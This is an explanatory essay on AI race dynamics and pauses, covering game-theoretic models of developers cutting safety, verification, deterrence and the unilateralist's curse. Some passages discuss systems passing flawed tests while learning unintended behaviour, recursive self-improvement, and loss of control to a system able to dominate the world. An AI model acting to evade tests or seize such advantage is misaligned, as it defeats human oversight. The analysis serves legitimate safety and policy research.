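# Why AI developers do not agree to pause, and how time pressure can produce a dangerous system nobody intended

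## What a pause would mean and why rivals might want one

A pause in artificial intelligence (AI) development is a temporary stop to building more capable AI systems. Its advocates argue that methods for making such systems safe are improving more slowly than the systems themselves. By the summer of 2026, some of those advocates worked at the companies that would have to stop. Development continued after employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged in a joint statement, reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

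Rival developers who would all prefer a slower pace may still fail to agree on one. A separate problem, easily confused with the first, is that a developer in a hurry may build something destructive without meaning to, even if it has no rivals.

### Who the developers are and what they cannot check

A frontier developer is a company or state project building AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The four American companies above are the usual examples, and Chinese companies are close behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant kind of thinking. State projects have so far been proposed more often than built. In 2024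 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among several such proposals and defines AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. This is difficult because developers train these systems on data and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so they can see what a system does in tests without knowing exactly what it has learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, illustrated this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) with a story that he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to spot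 camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The held-back photographs had the same flaw, so the researchers' check could not expose it.

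More testing would have prevented the tank detector's failure, but it may not be enough for a system more capable than any before it, because the conditions that matter most do not exist until the system does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody can have decisive evidence about aligning very capable AI before such AI exists, and that findings from weaker systems may not carry over. Researchers expect most current alignment techniques to work only up to a certain level of capability, called the safety threshold.

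The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose simple model Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt, compares this threshold with the capability a developer has reached so far. Development is safe while the threshold stays above that level. Evaluations help a developer estimate both, but the estimates help little if the developer cannot stop when its capability reaches the threshold.

Speed affects the gap directly. If racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it, so they get less done by the time any given capability arrives. Supporters of fast development raise the serious objection that slowing capability would slow safety work too, because alignment researchers need capable systems to study and increasingly use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but answer that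 laws, treaties and institutions also have to adapt, and that better machine learning does little to speed that up. The objection is also weaker against a pause than against never building capable systems, since researchers would still have the strongest existing systems to study during a pause.

### When AI helps to build its successors

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, may speed up progress and further shorten the time available. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount the extreme case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep finding more improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind.

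A small difference could determine whether such a process dies out or runs away. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared it with the first nuclear reactor, where the outcome depended on how many further fissions each fission caused. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the chain dies out after roughly 1,700 improvements. At 1.0006, the chain on average keeps growing. Developers could therefore improve their systems slowly and steadily and still move abruptly from the first case to the second.

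There is evidence of the early part of this process. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI model Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from AI assistance, according to Quartz (2026). These figures measure code and self-estimated output, not how much faster the models themselves improve, which also depends on computing power and on choosing the right experiments. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, disputes that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Even a milder acceleration would matter for a pause, because rivals would have less time to reach an agreement after the first sign of danger.

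### Pause, moratorium, pacing

A company can pause on its own. A moratorium is a pause that several actors agree on or an authority imposes, usually until some stated condition is met. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Public debate often confuses these terms. The employees who signed the 2026 statement, for instance, wanted the US government to help create the means to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasised that they had not asked for a stop or a pause.

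Any agreement to pause has to settle who stops. According to Quartz, Anthropic holds that a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would also need a way to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. If one company stopped alone, it would mainly change who leads.

The parties also have to specify what stops. A 2023 open letter asked for a halt to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, while the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* was aimed only at superintelligence. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes using tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when to stop. The choice matters because a halt to large training runs would leave people free to improve algorithms and chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such improvements eventually to let developers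 pass today's frontier without the largest data centres.

A pause also needs a condition for ending it. A fixed period, such as six months, is easy to check, but it can expire without any progress towards the safety threshold. The 2025 statement instead asked for a prohibition lasting until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with strong public support. In September 2026 state lawmakers called on companies to coordinate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", in a post that Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*. These conditions fit the purpose of a pause better than a date does, but they are harder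 to apply because somebody has to decide when they have been met. A developer losing money every month will read the evidence differently from one that has fallen behind and welcomes the delay.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the problem of agreement precise. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose to stop or race, and neither can hold the other to an agreement. In a race, each developer gains by being first and can go faster by taking less care. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

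**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had stopped.

That result is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. A developer that stopped alone would drop from 1 to 0. Stopping together is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 4 by continuing. Promises do not help, because even if A fully believes B's promise to stop, A still prefers 4 to 3.

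**Trust dilemma**

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the value of racing alone has changed, from 4 to 2. If A expects B to race, A still races, because 1 is better than 0. But if A expects B to stop, A now prefers to stop too, because 3 is better than 2. So there are two equilibria, one where both stop and one where both race, since in either case neither developer gains by switching alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

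Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B stopping. On average, stopping is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so A needs to believe that the chance of B stopping is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for stopping and 1 + 3*p* for racing, so racing is always worth 1 more, however much A trusts B.

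The more valuable joint restraint is, the less confident A needs to be that B will stop. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) values joint restraint at 10 and the other outcomes at 2, 1 and 0. With those values, restraint is A's better choice if A thinks the chance that B will stop is greater than one in nine. Nobody has measured the real values, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whose paper includes the prisoner's dilemma above, warn against reading much into the figures beyond their ranking.

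People disagree about how rivals rank the possible outcomes of racing and pausing. The Axios report called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman, writing about states, think that view misjudges what the winner would get. They argue that a system powerful enough to overwhelm every rival's military would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and that rivals who saw it coming might go to war to prevent it. A state confident that its rival had stopped would therefore not want to race. Their argument depends on decision-makers believing in those dangers. A developer that expects to keep control and to gain a great deal from winning still faces a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk.

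In a trust dilemma, verification may be enough to secure a pause, since each developer will stop once it is confident that the other has. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer will keep racing even if it knows its rival has stopped, and only a penalty for racing or a reward for stopping will change its choice.

Both tables are simplified. There are more than two real developers, and in many models extra players make restraint harder. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) explains why: if the total harm from one actor's defection is fixed and everyone shares it, each actor bears less of it as the group grows, while its private gain from defecting stays the same. Real developers also face the same choice repeatedly. Even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sometimes sustain restraint if they can detect cheating and punish it afterwards. This may offer little hope for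 AI if the first developer to cheat wins permanently.

### Harm that nobody chose

The players in both games know what they are choosing, but the tank researchers mistakenly believed they had a working detector, which had passed a test they trusted. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky calls this a technical failure, in which code does not do what its author thinks it does. A developer with a fixed launch date could fail in the same way even without competitors. An agreement among all developers to pause would not prevent such a failure unless they used the time to find tests that work. Competition contributes to the problem by making developers hurry.

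In the same chapter, Yudkowsky gave an early account of why agreement is difficult. He argued that slowing a dangerous technology takes the cooperation of a majority, and that halting one tends to require unanimity, which he thought impossible to get. He preferred to work on making the first very capable AI safe, since the outcome for everyone might depend on whichever system first crossed some threshold. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called the prize for being first a "decisive strategic advantage". In the definition that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, this is a lead large enough to enable "complete world domination". Roussel and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman as the first formal model of developers cutting safety to win. The political scientist Robert Jervis had already applied the trust dilemma to states and their armaments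 in 1978, under the name stag hunt.

Research on whether rivals can agree to pause includes mathematical models, experiments in which people play race games for money, surveys, and the history of moratoria on other dangerous research. The main evidence on unintended harm is engineering accidents that happened under deadline pressure and AI companies' own records of testing and incidents. The companies' written commitments and their dealings with one another up to December 2026 are relevant to both problems. Studies of competition law and verification examine the narrower question of whether developers who wanted to stop together could lawfully do so and check that the others had stopped.

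## Models of a race: why rivals cut safety they all value

In the two games above, a developer either stops or races. Real developers also choose how carefully to work, and a team that fears losing may take fewer precautions than it would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of that choice, and several later papers extend the model.

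### How a narrow lead uses up safety

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

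A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds a rival's success. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). If the leader works at safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by giving up enough precautions to close the gap, which means working at a level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Undercutting the leader pays when

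*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/*e* before the second team is tempted to overtake, so its equilibrium safety level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if that ratio is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The leader chooses complete safety only if enmity is 0.3 or less.

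This can happen without either team being reckless. At an enmity of 1, if the leader starts out completely safe, the second team can win by cutting its safety to just below 0.7. The leader responds by cutting its own to just below 1, the second team cuts a little further, and so on, until the second team has no precautions left and the leader's safety is at 0.3.

At an enmity of 0.5, the teams stop cutting precautions sooner, with the leader's at 0.6 and the second team's at 0.3. The race is then worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the second team. If both had taken complete precautions, the leader would still have won, and the outcome would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the second team. They cannot sustain that outcome, because the second team could get almost 0.7 instead of 0.5 by undercutting the leader. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players choose a level of precaution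 rather than one of two options.

Enmity measures how much a team cares about who wins compared with how much it cares about avoiding disaster, and it need not involve hostility. Suppose a company values its own success at 10, a rival's success at 4 and a disaster at 0. The difference between the first two is 6, out of a full range of 10, so its enmity is 0.6. If the company came to believe that a disaster would be much worse, say −20, the range would grow to 30 and its enmity would fall to 0.2. In this model, fear of disaster makes a race safer by lowering enmity.

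*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which a shared catastrophe cancels out of each racer's calculation, so even a very large one does not hold anybody back. The loss cancels only if a developer expects to bear it equally whether it or its rival moves first. A developer therefore has a reason to be careful if it believes its own caution changes the odds of disaster, but not if it thinks someone else will cause the disaster anyway.

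### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

The average danger of a race depends on how large the leads tend to be. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners in deciding who wins. They then compare three states of knowledge. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 1 and µ set to 2, which makes the largest possible capability gap between teams twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Because these inputs are invented, the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

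**Chance of disaster**

| Teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. With more teams in the race, the second-placed team is usually closer to the leader. When teams know nothing about capability, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it loses less by making its AI riskier. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra rivals can make the race safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely beats four others.

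Recent economic models mostly show that more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical number of firms above which all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each company races harder as the number of companies grows, partly because, as Dasdan argued, each bears a smaller share of the harm. That result holds if the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on how many companies there are. If each new company instead adds its own fixed hazard, individual companies may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

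Less intuitively, with two teams the risk in the table rises from zero to 42% as they learn more about where they stand. A team that knows only its own capability takes chances when it is weak. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the leader takes chances whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both of them are, and that happens much more often.

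In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know more about each other are sometimes safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability run a 78% risk, which falls to 67% if they also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other.

The result also depends on the best score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. Performance is again capability minus safety, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how reliably the better performer wins. A state that is ahead by 0.3 wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 86% of the time at a decisiveness of 6. In the limit of infinite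 decisiveness, the better performer always wins and the model gives the 2013 result.

They find that public information makes states compete less when it shows they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when it shows they are close. In a very decisive race, the second effect can outweigh the first. When luck matters more, a small sacrifice of safety no longer guarantees victory, so close rivals cut safety less and openness becomes safer than secrecy. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, this happens when decisiveness falls below about 6. They think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology nears completion and researchers become surer of what will work. If so, openness would help early in a race but could do harm near its end.

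Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans could not verify this and rushed to build. When they discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik in 1957, publicly demonstrating its progress in a close contest, and the United States revived a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent. These cases show states responding to what they believed about a rival. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model and did not measure how many precautions either side gave up.

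Even where secrecy makes a one-off race safer, it would hinder a pause. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. In their 2013 model, knowing whether a rival has stopped, as opposed to how capable it is, has no use because nobody can stop and wait for others to follow. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can respond to each other, and development runs further when they learn more slowly that a rival has stopped.

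Gan considers an ideal case in which every company immediately publishes its findings on capability. No company can get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the 2013 model, by contrast, two equally capable teams take no precautions, because each can still get ahead by being less careful. Gan's ideal case removes that possibility because every company works from the same frontier. Real publication, as Gan notes, is late and incomplete, so it could show companies how close their rivals are without removing the advantage of moving first.

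### Races in which waiting teaches something

A team in the 2013 model gains nothing by waiting, but a few more years of study would make many technologies less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Waiting may make deployment safer, but the rival may deploy first.

This changes which races are the most dangerous. In the earlier model, when information is public, a tie is the worst case. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a gap if the rivals are bitterly opposed and the one behind is still fairly capable. That laggard has little hope of winning by waiting, so it gambles on technology it does not yet understand. If it caught up, it would have a fair chance of winning later with something safer, so it could wait. If the rivals are only moderately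 hostile, or the laggard is too weak for a gamble to succeed, it does not gamble, and the risk rises if it catches up.

These models therefore do not support "keep a safe lead" as general advice. A large lead is reassuring when the rival has no realistic chance of winning, but a moderate lead over a capable and frightened rival may be worse than no lead.

Stafford and colleagues also find that progress on safety can partly or wholly cancel its own benefit. If the most powerful version of a technology is too dangerous for either side to use, they may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer. Economists call this risk compensation. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, or if the rivals were going to use it anyway, in which case any improvement is pure gain. For AI, this suggests that a partial advance in alignment could lead developers to deploy a system sooner, and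 that the total risk might not fall.

### When one optimist is enough

If enmity is 0 in the 2013 model, every team takes complete precautions. This does not show that real developers who trusted one another and wanted the same thing would be safe, because the teams in the model know exactly how risky their own systems are, and real developers do not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even actors trying to behave responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

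Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out the consequences of such disagreement when any one actor can go ahead alone. Suppose that a certain kind of system is in fact dangerous, and that each of *N* developers will release it only if it judges the system safe. Each has a probability *p* of getting this wrong, independently of the others. The probability that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

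1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The developer with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the lot's value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't require selfishness, since everyone in their model acts for the common good.

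Bostrom and colleagues mention a case in which the unilateralist's curse and a race may have combined. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, assumed that others were making the same discovery, and decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his decision to confide in others was a mistake.

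Mistakes by individual developers can also block agreements that need everyone's consent. If any of five developers can veto a worthwhile moratorium, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, it fails 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

Voting is the simplest of the remedies they discuss. If the five developers followed a majority vote, the group would choose wrongly only if at least three of them were wrong at once, which would happen less than 1% of the time. But each developer must agree beforehand to be bound by the vote, and developers have so far failed to reach that kind of agreement.

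A developer could also correct for the curse by itself. Its decision only matters if everyone else has held back, and if they have, they probably saw something wrong. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to 15 people whose impressions are each right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful project has about a 99% chance of going ahead. If they allow for what the others' restraint implies, each person who likes the project acts only about 15% of the time, and the chance that a harmful project goes ahead falls to about 43%. That is still high, and they now also miss some good projects. The correction may be weaker still among AI companies, because a rival that has not released a system may not have finished building it, rather than having judged it unsafe.

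How far the 41% applies to AI depends on whether developers' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and often use similar tests. If all five relied on one flawed test, like the photographs in the tank story, the chance that anyone went ahead would fall back to 10%. But if one did, all five would, and a vote would not stop them.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a broader objection to their own argument, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with somebody ignoring the majority. They reply that the successes may be better remembered than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in times when people deferred too much. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that ordinary institutions often contain the problem. For example, a chemist who wrongly thinks a molecule is promising does little damage,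 because drug trials exist to catch the error. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme dangers, in areas with weak regulation, and for new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories.

### Where the assumptions are doubtful

All the race models depend on a prize for coming first, and the 2013 model gives all of it to one team. That may be right for a system that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but it describes the present market poorly, because several companies sell comparable products and the runner-up still has customers. In the model, a smaller gap between winning and losing means lower enmity and so more safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people who favour racing may be overestimating what the winner would get. But developers act on what they believe about the prize, as in the two basic games.

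The 2013 model also counts only the winner's precautions, although a company that comes second may still have run dangerous experiments. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too and find that the race becomes more dangerous. Each side's precautions now protect its rival as well as itself, so each relies more on the other to take them. On this point, the 2013 model understates the danger of the race.

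Another simplification is that teams choose only once. AI companies release system after system, and customers, regulators and rivals see some of the results. *To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single contest with a series of rounds in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed. Teams that skip precautions may be caught and earn nothing. If one of two teams skips them and works one and a half times as fast as the other, it takes 60% of the market instead of half, but a one-in-six chance of being caught cancels its expected gain for the round. Stopping can also be stable when companies respond to each other over time, as in some of the cases in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

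Finally, the 2013 model assumes that safety work only slows a team down while the race lasts. In practice, much safety work also improves the product, since a model that ignores instructions or invents facts is hard to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies' spending on safety is difficult to separate from their spending on quality, and that fierce competition should encourage safety spending for many kinds of accident. It also argues that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, citing reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers notice everyday failures and can switch to a competitor, but they have no experience of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. The assumption that safety only slows a team down is therefore most plausible for the dangers that a pause is meant to prevent.

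## Models of restraint: when stopping serves a rival's own interest

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked if he would call for a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange, take it to suggest that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

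Unlike the 2013 race model, several newer models let the players stop. In these models, companies and states hold back only when doing so serves their own interest.

### Keeping level with the safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, models two companies that each choose a speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. There is no danger as long as the more capable company is at or below a safety threshold. If it is above the threshold, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do, so a company's capability grows faster than the threshold at full speed and at the same rate as the threshold at speed *g*.

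Each company's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) as its own capability rises, and shrink at a smaller rate β (beta) as its rival's rises. If both race, each company's profits grow at the net rate α − β, which does not account for harm to anyone else.

Suppose that net growth is 10% a year when both race, that *g* is 0.5, and that the companies discount future profits at 12% a year. They start level with each other and with the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If both pace at the threshold forever, their profits grow at half the racing rate, 5%, and no disaster happens. That stream of profits is worth

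1 / (0.12 − 0.05) = 14.3.

If both race, profits grow at 10%, but each year's profits arrive only if disaster has not struck first. With a constant yearly risk of 3%, racing is worth

1 / (0.12 − 0.10 + 0.03) = 20.

At a risk of 8%, racing is worth only 10. Pacing and racing are worth the same at a risk of 5%, which equals the yearly growth that pacing gives up.

This arithmetic compares only the cases in which both companies pace or both race, so it does not show what one company would do if it doubted the other. The paper gives two cutoffs for that decision. Pacing cannot last below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium above (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, the cutoffs are 5% and 10%.

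| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14.3 | 20 | racing only |
| 8% | 14.3 | 10 | racing or pacing |
| 12% | 14.3 | 7.1 | pacing only |

The cutoffs differ because a company loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A company that slows down alone gives up 10 percentage points of growth. If both slow down, each gives up only 5, because its rival's slowdown restores part of the growth it loses. A leader facing a rival that never slows down will therefore hold back only to avoid a risk of more than 10% a year. If the risk is 8% a year, both companies would be better off pacing, but both may still race.

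At 3%, by contrast, the companies race because both earn more by racing. In this version of the model they are never in a prisoner's dilemma, because if one company speeds up, its rival sees the change at once and speeds up too, so neither can profit from the other's restraint. The public might still object to the race at 3%, since it could lose far more in a disaster than the two companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies counted those losses.

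Pacing requires a bigger sacrifice from the leader than from its rival. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a company that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. If the leader starts at the threshold, it slows to the threshold's pace and lets its advantage disappear, and from then on the two advance together. In one example, with a risk between the two cutoffs, a leader that slows down while its rival never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The loss is only 1.5%, but it makes racing the better choice. The leader gives up its lead only if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up.

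The companies can also pause too late. Once they are above the threshold, their existing systems remain a risk even during a pause, until safety work catches up. In the 8% example, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched companies both do better by pausing than by racing only if safety work catches up in less than about three years.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because developers give up less growth to stay level with the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 4%. Pacing then becomes possible at a risk of 3%, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium at 8%. This is more encouraging than the result of Stafford and colleagues, in which partial progress on safety could tempt rivals into using a dangerous technology. However, if the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even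 when safety advances almost as fast as full-speed development.

The result also depends on safety progress continuing at the same rate during a slowdown. If alignment researchers need increasingly capable systems to study, slower development would reduce *g*, raise both cutoffs and make pacing harder to sustain. In the model, neither company can raise *g* by spending more on safety.

### Threats, and the time it takes to notice cheating

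The threat of retaliation can sustain such an arrangement. Under a grim trigger strategy, both companies pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. The threat is credible only if racing is the best reply to a rival that races, which in this model means that the risk is at or below the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh show that within that range, the threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if each company does at least as well when both pace as when both race.

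The analysis so far assumes that each company sees the other's progress immediately, but in practice AI companies train and use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A company can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and responds.

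In the 8% example, secretly racing with a lag of *L* years is worth 20 − 10*e*^(−0.05*L*), where *e* is about 2.718. With no lag, it is worth 10, compared with 14.3 for pacing. It reaches 14.3 at a lag of about 11 years, so an ordinary delay before release would not make secret racing the better choice. But the longest tolerable lag falls to three years at a risk of 6%, and to only seven months at 5.2%. Hidden capability therefore matters most when restraint is only slightly better than racing. These lags are calculated from invented inputs, and a steeper reward for being ahead would shorten them.

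Companies could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. The paper suggests an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as a company's own staff, and gives METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. For simplicity, the paper assumes here that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. If an internal model could cause a disaster, secret racing would be less attractive to a cheat and more dangerous to everyone else.

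Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models companies that stop for good, which ends the risk. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, a company that stops would lose too much ground before its rival noticed and followed. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain to come eventually.

They then study a case in which each company would be willing to stop at once if the other did, but suspects that the other is a type that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the companies may stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, the chance that two rational companies race forever becomes very small.

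At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse. A company that will soon learn of its rival's stop loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and this temptation can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early. Stopping becomes self-enforcing again only when detection is faster still, so a slight improvement in monitoring could fail to produce restraint.

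Retaliation also deters only if there is time to carry it out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company can get ahead and earn more but never wins outright, so its rival can always respond. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries that ends when AGI arrives. In each round, each country develops AI at a baseline or accelerated pace, and AGI may arrive. If arrival is unlikely in any one round, the threat of permanent acceleration can sustain restraint, provided that careful development benefits the countries more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. As arrival becomes more likely, the gain from being first matters more and future punishment matters less. Such threats may therefore weaken just as developers come to believe they are close to AGI.

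States have harsher options than racing in response. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence system called mutual assured AI malfunction. States would threaten to disrupt any rival project heading for superintelligence through sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Unlike a threat to race, this threat could stop the leading project before it finished.

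Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not decide whether states should adopt this kind of deterrence. They worry that AI companies might become so good at resisting cyberattacks that only missiles could stop them, and that a state might launch missiles because it wrongly believed a rival was training a forbidden system. Deterrence also works only if the other side knows about the threat and believes it. They expect deterrence to delay progress rather than halt it, but think the delay could be useful.

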